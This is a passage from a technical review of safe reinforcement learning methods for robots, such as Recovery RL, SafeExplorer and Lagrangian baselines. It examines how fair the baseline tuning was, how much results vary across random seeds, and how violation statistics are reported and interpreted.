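On Ant, SafeExplorer's task policy had learned to walk without the controller. On Go1 it still earned the highest reward, but without the controller it fell almost as often as PPO. In another batch of Go1 runs, the controller was still active on about 5% of steps at the end of training. Switching it off reduced the return by 11% and led to 0.39 falls per episode. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the controller as a permanent safeguard, so this isn't a failure by their standard. Someone who wanted to remove the controller after training would have to train the Go1 policy further.

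The partial version of Recovery RL depended even more on the controller. It fell about a tenth as many times as PPO while training on Go1, but more than PPO once the controller was off. The training count was low because the controller kept the robot upright, and the task policy had not learned to do so itself.

### How far the range of 21 to 255 extends

SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO also depends on when the controller takes over. In a separate batch with a larger trigger distance, SafeExplorer had 164 falls on HalfCheetah and PPO had 5,505, which is 34 times fewer for SafeExplorer instead of 255 times fewer. On Ant, SafeExplorer had 32 times fewer falls instead of 43. On Go1, the reduction shrank to 1.6 times when the distance was so large that the controller almost never stepped in.

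They also tested a fourth robot, Walker2D, which falls quickly and is hard to catch. They report its results in an appendix and don't include them in the range of 21 to 255. With their first trigger, even a controller that prevented 97% of falls in a separate screening test reduced training falls by at most 13%. That trigger measured how far the robot was from upright, and the robot could collapse without getting far enough to activate the controller.

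After the researchers recalibrated the trigger, falls dropped from 37,954 with PPO to 9,634 with SafeExplorer, a 3.9-fold reduction, but the reward was 25% lower. Without the controller, the trained policy earned a reward of 260, compared with 861 for PPO. A user who hasn't yet found a good trigger for their robot should probably expect something closer to what happened on Walker2D than to the 255-fold reduction on HalfCheetah.

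### Comparisons by rival authors

Each of these reruns comes from researchers proposing their own method. Zhang and colleagues introduced Unrolling Safety Layer, which penalises unsafe actions during training and then adjusts each proposed action until its estimated risk is acceptable. *SafeRL-Kit* introduced EPO, Zhang and Guo introduced SSkP, and Daneshmand and colleagues introduced SafeExplorer. In each case the new method performed best or close to best.

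The results may still be right. Researchers know their own method best and choose problems that it can solve, and Thananjeyan and colleagues had the same advantage when they tested Recovery RL. Comparisons are safest to rely on when the researchers running them developed neither method. For example, Zhang and colleagues had little to gain from ranking the Lagrangian method above Recovery RL. They weren't entirely neutral, though, because their own method is closely related to FAC and the Lagrangian method, and settings that suit one of these methods may suit the others.

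Researchers whose main contribution is a benchmark have less reason to favour a particular method, but neither CRAX nor Safety-Gymnasium includes a recovery method.

The reruns also differ from the original experiments in ways that matter for the result. The table shows which of four features of the original comparison each rerun kept.

| Comparison | Offline data for Recovery RL | Learned safety critic | Violation ends the episode | Lagrangian baseline |
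|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes |
| *SafeRL-Kit* | no | yes | no | yes |
| Zhang and Guo | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | no, but a ready controller | no | yes | yes |

None of the four reruns kept all of these features, so none directly contradicts the original finding that pretrained Recovery RL has a better ratio of successes to violations than a Lagrangian method given the same data. But Zhang and colleagues' results show that this advantage doesn't carry over to agents that start without offline data and continue after a violation. Zhang and Guo could have tested the original finding most easily, by adding a Lagrangian baseline with access to the same demonstrations.

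## Do the gains hold when the baselines are tuned as carefully?

Every method in these comparisons has settings that researchers choose before training, such as Recovery RL's danger threshold or the starting weight of a Lagrangian penalty. Poor settings can make a good method perform badly. If researchers tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, part of the published gain may come from the extra tuning.

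### What fair tuning requires

The checklist in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) covers most of the requirements for a fair hyperparameter search. Researchers should state which values they searched, use the same ranges for hyperparameters that two methods share, and give every tuned method the same budget. They should also test each candidate configuration on several seeds (the paper recommends at least five) and report final results on different seeds.

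Separate seeds are necessary because the best result in a search is partly luck. Suppose a method has 12 equally good settings, and violations per run are normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 between seeds. A researcher who tries every setting on two seeds and keeps the best will typically see it average about 28 violations. With only three settings, the best would average about 34. On fresh seeds, both averages would go back to 40. Unequal tuning budgets are a problem for the same reason, since the larger search here gains an apparent advantage of five or six violations by chance.

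Researchers can equalise tuning budgets by testing the same number of setting combinations for each method. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of one method with a single setting, tested at six values, and another with two settings, tested at three and two values, so that each gets six combinations. The paper adds that no procedure is perfectly fair, but that a systematic search is much better than the common practice of tuning by hand.

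A small search can also produce the wrong ranking. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares rankings from short searches with those from a full search of 200 trials. On tasks with a few discrete actions, agreement with the full search rose rapidly over the first 10 to 25 trials. On continuous-control tasks, the kind most robots perform, the ranking still depended on the number of trials after scores had begun to level off.

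Researchers should decide how they will choose the best setting before they see the results. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed rule to select the penalty weight for each task. The rule picks the weight with the lowest violation rate among those whose return is not clearly below the return without a penalty. On one task no weight qualified, so the researchers used the one that came closest and reported the exception.

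### How Recovery RL's designers tuned it

Thananjeyan and colleagues first tuned Recovery RL's risk discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ and danger threshold $\varepsilon$. They then gave the same two values to the baselines with a safety critic, so that every method would train its critic the same way. With those values fixed, they tuned the penalty weight $\lambda$ for the Lagrangian Relaxation, RCPO and Reward Penalty baselines. They say they tuned this weight heavily because it strongly affected the results.

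| Requirement | What the Recovery RL paper reports |
|---|---|
| Equal search budgets | no number of trials for any method |
| Stated search space | none, though a plot shows several values on one task |
| Selection rule | the best ratio of successes to violations on each task, for every method |
| Separate seeds for selection and reporting | not mentioned |

The researchers used the same selection rule for every method, which was fair to the baselines. But they also scored the methods on the ratio they used for selection, and that ratio exaggerates the effect of luck. The first violation halves it, so a setting could win the search just because it happened to avoid a single collision. If the reported runs included the ones used for selection, that luck would carry over into the results.

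Sharing the critic's settings keeps the comparison simple, but the shared values suited Recovery RL. Recovery RL uses the risk estimate as a switch, so it needs a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe actions. A Lagrangian method uses the estimate as a penalty and might learn more if the estimate rose gradually, starting further from the danger. With the maze's discount of 0.5, the estimate is close to zero until the agent is a few steps from a wall. A separate search over $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ for Lagrangian Relaxation would have shown whether the shared discount hurt its performance.

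SQRL and RSPO had no penalty search of their own. SQRL used the weight that worked best for Lagrangian Relaxation, while RSPO started at twice that weight and reduced it to zero over training. The weight may have been too high for SQRL, because its filter already removes many risky actions and a smaller penalty could have interfered less with learning the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues call SQRL the work most similar to their own, so a separate search was most important for that baseline.

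The paper also doesn't give the learning rate for the penalty weight, which determines how fast the weight adapts. If it was 0.0003, the same as for the neural networks, the weight would have changed by less than 1 over a thousand updates. On Navigation 1 the weight started at 5,000, so it would have acted almost like a fixed penalty. That might explain why the starting value had such a strong effect.

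Still, the researchers deserve credit for tuning the baselines at all and for publishing every chosen value, along with a sensitivity plot for Object Extraction with ten runs per setting. The baselines' successes and violations changed considerably with $\lambda$, while model-based Recovery RL kept violations fairly low over a range of thresholds $\varepsilon$ at a fixed discount. The plot doesn't show which method is easier to tune, because it covers only one task and a step in $\lambda$ isn't comparable to a step in $\varepsilon$. But low sensitivity would be an advantage on a robot, where every tuning run can cause more violations.

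### Settings the methods did not share

The published settings don't fully match the claim that all methods used the same discount and threshold. On three of the six simulated tasks, the two versions of Recovery RL used different values, so the baselines could match only one of them. Each cell gives $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, then $\varepsilon$.

| Task | Lagrangian Relaxation and RCPO | Recovery RL, model-free | Recovery RL, model-based |
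|---|---|---|---|
| Object Extraction | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.35 |
| Object Extraction (Dynamic Obstacle) | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.25 |
| Image Maze | 0.65, 0.1 | 0.65, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.05 |

(The paper prints the model-free values for Image Maze as "0.65, 0, 1", evidently a misprint.)

The difference in settings matters most on Object Extraction, where the model-based version won and the model-free version did much worse. The baselines had the model-free version's settings, which allow at most 4 steps of warning, while the model-based version's allow 6. The two extra steps could help when a block is about to tip. But on the task with the moving arm, the baselines had the winning version's settings, so the mismatch can't explain the result there. On Image Maze, both versions won, including the one whose settings the baselines shared.

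Model-based Recovery RL also has a planning horizon, which was 5, 10 or 15 steps depending on the task. The paper describes the discount and threshold as the only settings tuned for Recovery RL and doesn't explain how the horizon was chosen. Recovery RL also had two versions, which gave it two chances to beat the baselines on each task. Both versions won on the navigation and maze tasks, so the extra chance made no difference there, but it did on the extraction tasks.

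The baselines' penalty weights varied much more between tasks, from 10 to 5,000 for Lagrangian Relaxation, partly because the tasks' rewards differ in size. On the first two navigation tasks, the reward is minus the distance to the goal and starts at around −50 per step, while on Object Extraction it is −1 per step. A penalty therefore needs to be larger on those navigation tasks to have any effect.

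### Why Lagrangian methods are hard to tune

A standard Lagrangian method updates its penalty weight with

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda\,(C_k-d)\big)$$

where $C_k$ is the average episode cost at update $k$, $d$ is the cost budget and $\eta_\lambda$ is the learning rate. The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

A poorly chosen learning rate can make a Lagrangian baseline look bad on the number of violations during training, which is the measure recovery methods are meant to improve. Suppose the budget is 25, the agent starts at a cost of 100, and its behaviour won't change until the weight reaches 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight rises by 0.075 per update and gets there in 20 updates. With 0.0001 it takes 200, and the agent spends ten times as long over the budget. With 0.01 it takes 2, but one late update would push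 the weight to 2.25, and the agent might become too cautious to learn.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the instability. If the policy stays fixed at an average cost of $c$ and the budget is $d$, the best penalty weight $\lambda$ between 0 and some maximum is the one that minimises $\lambda(d-c)$. This is linear in $\lambda$, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. The best weight is zero when the cost is below the budget and jumps to the maximum when the cost goes above it, even if the researcher knows the cost exactly. A small learning rate slows this jump but delays the response, and a large one comes closer to switching the penalty fully on and off.

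Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate of the constraint weight in the plain Lagrangian method on a race-car task and in FAC on a driving task. The weight oscillated, and raising its learning rate could make performance much worse, especially for FAC. They recommend a learning rate for the weight far below the policy's, and in their main experiments they used 0.00001 for the weight and 0.0003 for the policy.

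In this comparison, the Lagrangian method usually had fewer violations than Recovery RL. Each method used one setting for every task, but the Lagrangian methods' learning rate followed the advice from a sensitivity study, while Recovery RL had no such study. This may have favoured the Lagrangian methods, although the original paper's comparison may have favoured Recovery RL.

*CSPO* reports similar problems for PPO-Lagrangian. A high starting weight often made the agent too cautious, while a low one could lead to long periods over the budget. The documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used code library, warns of the same trade-off in *Lagrangian Methods*. OmniSafe's developers had less reason to exaggerate the problem than *CSPO* or Zhang and colleagues, who were promoting alternatives to Lagrangian methods. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods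 in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also found that results are highly sensitive to the penalty weight.

Changing only the update rule for the penalty weight can greatly reduce violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports up to 74% fewer violations with a new rule, a reduction by a factor of nearly four. This is a best case, and the measure differs from Recovery RL's ratio, but it suggests that a better Lagrangian baseline could erase a twofold gain like the smallest ones reported for Recovery RL. Tuning alone is much less likely to explain a twentyfold gain.

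### A tuned Lagrangian method on Safety Gym

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the penalty weight as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. In simplified form, their weight is

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{i\le k}e_i+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big),\qquad e_k=C_k-d$$

The first term responds to the current error, the middle term adds up past errors, and the last responds to how fast the error is changing. The standard method corresponds to the middle term, so it reacts slowly. Stooke and colleagues reported less overshoot, better results on Safety Gym and less sensitivity to settings. They also made the controller independent of the scales of reward and cost, which could have narrowed the wide range of weights that Thananjeyan and colleagues needed.

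The new terms still need tuning. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) tuned $K_I$ and $K_P$ sequentially on six Safety Gym tasks, trying four values of $K_I$ and then six of $K_P$. They used "a few runs" for the first stage, but they state every value they tried. The table shows the results at the end of training, over five seeds. The last column shows their own method, Simmer, added to the same algorithm.

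| Task (level 1) | Chosen $K_P$ | Return | Final cost | Cost rate over training | Cost rate with Simmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 0.0251 | 0.0177 |
| Point Button | 5 | 10.5 | 24.0 | 0.0256 | 0.0183 |
| Point Push | 0.5 | 10.5 | 23.6 | 0.0228 | 0.0177 |
| Car Goal | 0.05 | 27.5 | 22.7 | 0.0255 | 0.0178 |
| Car Button | 1 | 1.1 | 25.0 | 0.0255 | 0.0181 |
| Car Push | 0.1 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 0.0201 | 0.0144 |

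Over the whole of training, the tuned method's cost rate was at most 3% above the target of 0.025 on all six tasks. The method also had much higher returns than CPO and the 2019 Lagrangian baselines, although Sootla and colleagues left those at their default settings. The best $K_P$ varied by a factor of 100 between tasks, so using Car Goal's value on Point Button might have made the baseline much weaker.

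Simmer starts with a budget of 10 and raises it to 25 in steps of 5. The agent also observes how much of its budget is left. If the four stages are equally long, the average budget is 17.5, which corresponds to a cost rate of 0.0175. The measured rates on five of the six tasks were between 0.0177 and 0.0183, so the cost largely followed the budget.

The violation count of a tuned Lagrangian method therefore depends heavily on the budget the researcher sets. In a comparison with a recovery method, a budget of 25 would allow the Lagrangian method 25 unsafe steps per episode. Setting the budget to zero doesn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues did this on Stabilization, CPO and both 2019 Lagrangian methods failed to improve their policies and still violated the constraint. A fair search over the baseline's settings would have to include the budget.

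Careful tuning doesn't always help. In *Saute RL* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, the PID version performed about as well as TRPO-Lagrangian "even after significant tuning efforts". On a Car Goal task, its average cost during training was slightly lower (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

### A search that favoured the baseline

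Researchers can also tune a rival method more than their own. Tangri and Calliess (2026) did this in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* when they tested their method, Canary, which limits the probability of a high-cost episode instead of the average cost. Canary has no recovery policy, but the tuning protocol would work equally well for a method that has one.

They searched settings only for CPPO, a Lagrangian baseline that penalises the least safe episodes. For each of three tasks, they tested a grid of 12 combinations, with two seeds per combination on the first two tasks and five on the third. They also tried stronger penalties on the first two tasks. They then reran the leading candidates with 30 seeds and chose the one that stayed within the limit most reliably, using reward to break ties. Canary kept the default step size of CPO, the algorithm it builds on.

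The constraint allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost threshold. In the second half of training, CPPO exceeded the threshold in 4.8%, 4.5% and 35.4% of episodes on the three tasks, compared with 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% for Canary. The search makes it unlikely that poor settings caused CPPO's failure. On the third task, all 12 combinations of settings ended with rates between 32% and 37%. On the first, stronger penalties helped up to a point and then made learning unstable, and no penalty in a fortyfold range brought the rate down to 2%.

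A reader can be fairly confident that Canary's advantage over CPPO didn't come from neglecting the baseline, but the protocol has gaps. Tangri and Calliess don't say whether the 30 seeds for the final choice were separate from the 30 in the results, although any luck from reusing them would have helped CPPO. They ran no search for the other two constrained baselines, and they chose cost limits that Canary's own, stricter constraint could satisfy. Canary's safety also reduced its reward. It earned 81 on the first task, while CPO earned 203 but exceeded the limit, at 3.0%.

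### What the missing comparison would cost

No recovery method seems to have been compared with a Lagrangian baseline tuned to this standard. Thananjeyan and colleagues searched for penalty weights but not for the critic's settings or, as far as they report, the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used one setting for all tasks, and Zhang and Guo had no Lagrangian baseline. Daneshmand and colleagues tried several values for two baselines, but both were adaptations of earlier recovery methods.

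A thorough search takes many runs. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of agents that can ask an expert for advice, gives each method 30 search trials of 20 seeds each, then uses 100 fresh seeds for the final results on most tasks. That is up to 700 runs per method and task. Applying the same procedure to the eight methods and six simulated tasks in the Recovery RL paper, counting both versions of Recovery RL, would take up to 33,600 runs, compared with 480 for the paper's main results.

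A smaller design could test 12 settings on five seeds each and then run the best setting on 30 new seeds, for 90 runs per method and task. The full set of methods and tasks would need 4,320 runs, nine times the original number. Even 90 runs would be impractical on a surgical robot, so the search would have to happen in simulation.

Researchers could answer the main question without testing every method or task. They could compare model-based Recovery RL with a PID-Lagrangian method on the Maze and Object Extraction tasks, using the same offline data for both and tuning the discount and threshold separately for each. That would take 360 runs, fewer than the original experiments took.

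## Do the gains hold across random seeds?

Recovery RL's main simulated results come from ten runs per method and task. The runs differ only in their random seed, which sets chance details such as the networks' starting weights and the exploration noise. A real gain should appear again with new seeds. The largest gains over agents with no protection almost certainly would, but twofold gains over another safe method often come from too few runs to tell. The upper end of Recovery RL's reported range of gains also fell from 80-fold to 20-fold between two versions of the paper.

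### Why violation counts vary so much

A method that prevents most violations produces small counts, which are noisy. Suppose a method averages five violations per run. If the violations happened independently and at a steady rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The standard deviation would be about 2.2, so runs with 3 or 7 violations would be ordinary.

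Real runs vary more than that, because chance events early in training affect what happens later. One maze robot may find a route down the middle of the corridor, while another learns a route that hugs the wall and keeps clipping it. If the second robot later finds a better route, its return recovers, but its cumulative violation count never goes down. An unreliable recovery policy can make this worse. On Ant, Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent keeps returning to unsafe states, recovery keeps failing, and the agent never learns to avoid those states on its own.

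Let $\Lambda$ be the number of violations to expect from a particular seed, given its early luck. The variance of the count $V$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(V)=\mathbb{E}[\Lambda]+\mathrm{Var}(\Lambda)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\Lambda]$ is the Poisson noise and $\mathrm{Var}(\Lambda)$ comes from the differences between seeds. The differences between seeds can easily dominate. SafeExplorer averaged 15.3 falls on HalfCheetah over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 14.7. Poisson noise alone would have given 3.9. The variance is 14 times the mean, and that is the lowest multiple for any method and robot in the main comparison.

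The counts are also skewed. They can't go below zero, but a bad run can go very high. Daneshmand and colleagues call cumulative falls "heavy-tailed across seeds", and their averages show how heavy the tail can be. The partial version of Recovery RL averaged 1,298 falls on HalfCheetah with a standard deviation of 2,492. The worst run in any set must satisfy

$$\max_i V_i \ge \frac{\sum_i V_i^2}{\sum_i V_i}$$

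so at least one of those ten runs had about 5,600 falls or more, over 40% of the total. In the separate batch of ten runs at the same setting, the average was 2,852. That looks like a different result, but the gap between the two averages is smaller than its own standard error of about 1,700. The same method with the same settings can double its average violation count by chance, even with ten seeds.

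### From a warning in 2018 to current practice

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) made this problem widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that they looked as though they came from different algorithms.

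More seeds would help, but deep reinforcement learning runs take a lot of computation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended ways to draw more reliable conclusions from a few runs. One is to report bootstrap intervals instead of single averages. The researcher draws runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, and plots of the share of runs that reach each score.

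McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. Of these, 38 discussed neither multiple runs nor variance, and only 22 used multiple runs and analysed how much they varied. These shares may not carry over to recovery research, because cybersecurity is a different field from robot safety, but the review's advice still applies. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and preferably 20 or 50, with intervals and a measure of the worst outcomes.

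Even 20 runs can be too few. In one of their own experiments, an agent learned to find security holes in deliberately vulnerable web applications. Over 20 runs each, it found 75.2% of the holes with the original description of the environment and 85.3% with a corrected one. They call the improvement significant, but their intervals imply a difference of about −8 to 28 percentage points.

SafeExplorer's ablations include a newer case like Henderson's. A variant that did not imitate successful recoveries earned an average reward of 3,870 on HalfCheetah over five seeds, but 2,608 over ten.

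### How wide is the interval around a gain?

Suppose a recovery method truly averages 5 violations per run and a baseline truly averages 10. The true gain is then 2. If each method has $n$ runs, the standard error of the logarithm of the measured gain $R$ is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}(\ln R)=\sqrt{\frac{\varphi}{5n}+\frac{\varphi}{10n}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the variance of the counts divided by their mean. For Poisson counts, $\varphi$ is 1. The 95% interval runs from $R\,e^{-1.96\,\mathrm{SE}}$ to $R\,e^{1.96\,\mathrm{SE}}$.

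With three seeds, the expected totals are 15 and 30 violations. The standard error of the log ratio is $\sqrt{1/15+1/30}\approx 0.32$, which gives a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.7 around a measured gain of 2. The table also covers ten seeds and a more realistic variance.

| Variance of the counts | Three seeds | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| equal to the mean | 1.1 to 3.7 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| four times the mean | 0.6 to 6.9 | 1.0 to 3.9 |

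If the variance is four times the mean, three seeds can't even show which method is safer. The table's intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they were calculated as if the variance were known. Estimating the variance from the same three runs per method would give an interval of about 0.3 to 12.

Large gains need far fewer seeds than small ones. Suppose the standard deviation equals the mean for both methods, as it nearly does for SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah. To exclude a gain of 1 (no difference), an experiment that measures a gain of $g$ needs about

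$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{1.96}{\ln g}\right)^2$$

runs per method. That comes to 16 runs for a twofold gain and 7 for a threefold one. Even then, the experiment would succeed only about half the time, because chance can push the measured gain below the true one. For a twentyfold gain, the formula gives a single run, although one run per method can't show how much the runs vary.

Recovery RL reports a threefold gain in its robot experiment, based on three runs per method. If Recovery RL and a baseline were equally good, all three Recovery RL runs would still beat all three baseline runs one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs rank highest. With ten runs per method, the chance of all the Recovery RL runs beating all the baseline runs would be one in 184,756. Using three runs is understandable on a delicate surgical robot, but they can provide only modest evidence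 on their own.

### Averaging the ratio

Recovery RL's main measure is (successes + 1) / (violations + 1), and averaging it over seeds creates another problem. Suppose two methods each have three runs with 299 successes per run and the same total number of violations, but all of Method A's violations happen in one run.

| | Violations in each run | Ratio in each run | Mean of the ratios | Ratio of the mean counts |
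|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0, 0, 9 | 300, 300, 30 | 210 | 75 |
| Method B | 3, 3, 3 | 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 75 |

Averaging the three ratios makes Method A look 2.8 times better than Method B, but averaging the counts before dividing gives a tie. The tie is the fairer description of the damage because both methods caused nine violations.

The gap arises because the first violation lowers the ratio far more than later ones do. In general,

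$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{V+1}\right]\ge\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[V]+1}$$

and the two sides move further apart as the counts become more uneven. Take a method with 299 successes and an average of five violations per run. If the counts are Poisson, the average ratio is about 60. If the variance is four times the mean (under a standard model for uneven counts, the negative binomial), the average ratio rises to about 90. The method has gained 50% by becoming less predictable.

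Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the mean and standard error of the ratio of successes to violations over ten runs, which suggests that they averaged the ratios from individual runs. Averaging this way would favour whichever method had more runs with no violations. Recovery RL almost never violated the constraint on the first two navigation tasks, so it may have benefited most there. Readers can check this by dividing the average successes by the average violations in the supplement's plots. The ratio of mean successes to mean violations would be a better summary, with a bootstrap interval that resamples whole runs so that each run's successes and violations stay together.

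### What the IQM hides

The IQM works well for return because it keeps one run that never learns the task, or one that does unusually well by chance, from distorting the average of a few runs. It is less suited to violations because it discards the worst runs, and one of those may be the run that breaks the robot.

Suppose a method has 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 40 and 90 violations in eight runs. The IQM drops the two lowest and two highest counts and averages the rest, which gives 2.5. A second method has 5 violations in every run, so its IQM is 5. By this measure, the first method is twice as safe, although it averages 17.6 violations per run. Its IQM would still be 2.5 if the worst run had 9,000 violations instead of 90.

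The tuning experiments for SafeExplorer contain a less extreme example. In those experiments, the partial version of Recovery RL at its default setting had between 523 and 6,916 falls per run on Go1, with an average of 2,132 over ten runs. The worst run accounted for about a third of the falls, and the other nine averaged 1,600. An IQM would exclude the worst run. Daneshmand and colleagues use the IQM in their plots, but their main table gives the mean and standard deviation of total falls, which include the bad runs.

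A paper that reports an IQM of violations should therefore put several other figures beside it:

- the mean, which reflects the total damage
- the count for every run, or at least the worst one
- the average of the worst quarter of runs, which is 65 for the uneven method above and 5 for the steady one
- the share of runs that stayed within a limit chosen in advance, such as the number of repairs a laboratory can afford

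Tangri and Calliess show how much the share of seeds that meet a limit can add to the average. They ran 30 seeds, and their limit allowed at most 2% of episodes in the second half of training to exceed a cost threshold. On IcyLake, a small grid world with slippery tiles, a variant of CPO that limits the cost of the worst episodes averaged 2.0%, right at the limit, but only 53% of its seeds met it. Their own method, Canary, averaged 1.6%, and 87% of its seeds met the limit. The standard error of Canary's average implies that at least one of the seeds that missed the limit had a rate of roughly 10%, five times the limit.

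A method with a poor average can also have many good runs. On a navigation task, the Lagrangian baseline CPPO averaged 4.5%, more than double the limit, although 47% of its seeds stayed within it. CPPO might still be useful to someone who could train several policies and keep one, but someone training on a single physical robot would have about an even chance of exceeding the limit.

None of these figures account for violations that didn't occur in the sampled runs. If all ten runs of a method finish without a violation, the data are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 26% that the next run will have one. After only three such runs, the chance could be as high as 63%.

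### Two versions of the Recovery RL paper

Thananjeyan and colleagues used three seeds for every experiment in an earlier version of their paper. The published version has ten seeds in simulation, and its largest gains are much smaller.

| | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds per method in simulation | 3 | 10 |
| Gain over the next best method in simulation | 2 to 80 times | 2 to 20 times |
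| Main robot task | reach a target without entering an invisible zone | reach a target without touching physical obstacles |
| Runs per method on the robot | 3 | 3 |
| Gain over the next best method on the robot | 12 times | 3 times |

In simulation, the gains measured before the extra seeds were added were plausibly due in part to luck. If Recovery RL had no violations and a baseline had 79, with equal successes, the gain would be 80. Three violations in each Recovery RL run would reduce it to 20, and a new set of seeds could easily produce those three violations.

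The top of a range is also the number most affected by luck, because it comes from whichever of the six tasks turned out best. Suppose the true gain were 20 on every task. With the noise in the earlier example (a variance of four times the mean), the largest of six measured gains would typically be around 45 with three seeds and around 31 with ten. The bottom of the range stayed at 2 in both versions.

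The drop from 12 to 3 in the robot figures isn't evidence about seeds, because the main task changed and both versions had three runs. Thananjeyan and colleagues moved the original robot task to the supplement and give no new gain for it there.

On the second navigation task, the danger threshold also rose from 0.1 to 0.2 for Recovery RL and for the baselines that share its critic. The other published settings for the simulated tasks are the same in both versions. But something else probably changed, because the two versions differ on why violations happened. The table gives the share of Recovery RL's violations that occurred while the recovery policy was in control.

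| Task | Model-free, earlier | Model-free, published | Model-based, earlier | Model-based, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94% | 83% | 94% | 86% |
| Image Maze | 19% | 72% | 17% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 99% | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Object Extraction (Dynamic Obstacle) | 94% | 55% | 83% | 27% |

Between the earlier version and the published one, the critic went from missing most of the violations in Image Maze to detecting most of them. With the moving arm, it went from detecting most violations to missing nearly half under model-free recovery and most under model-based recovery. The share of violations detected with the moving arm under model-free recovery fell by 39 percentage points, almost eight times the combined standard error, so seeds alone are very unlikely to explain the change. The code, the offline data or the environment may have changed, and any of these could also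 have affected the gains.

The published range is the better estimate because it comes from more than three times as many runs. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the fall from 80 to 20 was due to the seeds.

### Which differences clear their intervals?

The recovery studies vary widely in how many runs they use and how they report the spread.

| Study | Runs per method | Spread reported for violations |
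|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, earlier version | 3 | standard error, in plots |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, published version | 10 in simulation, 3 on the robot | standard error in simulation, every run shown for the robot |
| *SafeRL-Kit* | 5 | confidence intervals |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 95% confidence intervals |
| Zhang and Guo | 3 | none in the table of reward per violation |
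| Daneshmand and colleagues | 10 | standard deviations, and bootstrap intervals for the gains over PPO |

Among the other recovery methods, SAILR had eight or ten runs, depending on the task, and MESA and TU-Recovery had five each. Recovery RL's gains are hard to check because its violation counts appear only as curves, though the results of Zhang and colleagues are easier.

Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between their averages is clear, so comparing them by eye can mislead. If the intervals extend $h_1$ and $h_2$ on either side of their averages, the interval for the difference extends about $\sqrt{h_1^2+h_2^2}$ on either side of the difference. The table applies this formula to cost rates over training. Each cell gives Recovery RL's rate minus the other method's, in percentage points, so a negative number means Recovery RL was safer.

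| Task | Against Lagrangian | Against FAC | Against TD3 (no constraint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 0.2 ± 4.3 | 6.4 ± 2.8 | −54.3 ± 6.5 |
| Stabilization | 7.6 ± 2.2 | 14.6 ± 2.0 | −3.4 ± 3.5 |
| PathTracking | 12.9 ± 8.5 | 13.2 ± 8.6 | −17.1 ± 9.1 |
| Safety Gym | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | −6.4 ± 0.6 |
| PandaPush | −4.2 ± 3.8 | 1.9 ± 4.0 | −6.2 ± 5.0 |
| SafeDriving | 3.1 ± 0.5 | 4.1 ± 0.3 | −0.8 ± 0.9 |

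Recovery RL was clearly safer than unconstrained TD3 on four tasks and fell just short of a clear advantage on the other two. It was clearly less safe than the Lagrangian method on four tasks and than FAC on five. Its one win over the Lagrangian method was on PandaPush, where the interval for the difference barely excludes zero, although the two methods' separate intervals overlap. If all the methods were equally safe, chance alone would produce about one false difference among the table's 18 comparisons, so this narrow win deserves some caution. The losses on Stabilization, Safety Gym and SafeDriving are far too large to be due to chance.

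SafeExplorer's gains over PPO are also much larger than chance would explain. Daneshmand and colleagues report a 255-fold reduction on HalfCheetah (95% interval 148 to 491), a 43-fold reduction on Ant (27 to 79), and a 21-fold reduction on Go1 (18 to 25). The HalfCheetah estimate is uncertain by a factor of more than three, but even the lower end of its interval is a 148-fold reduction.

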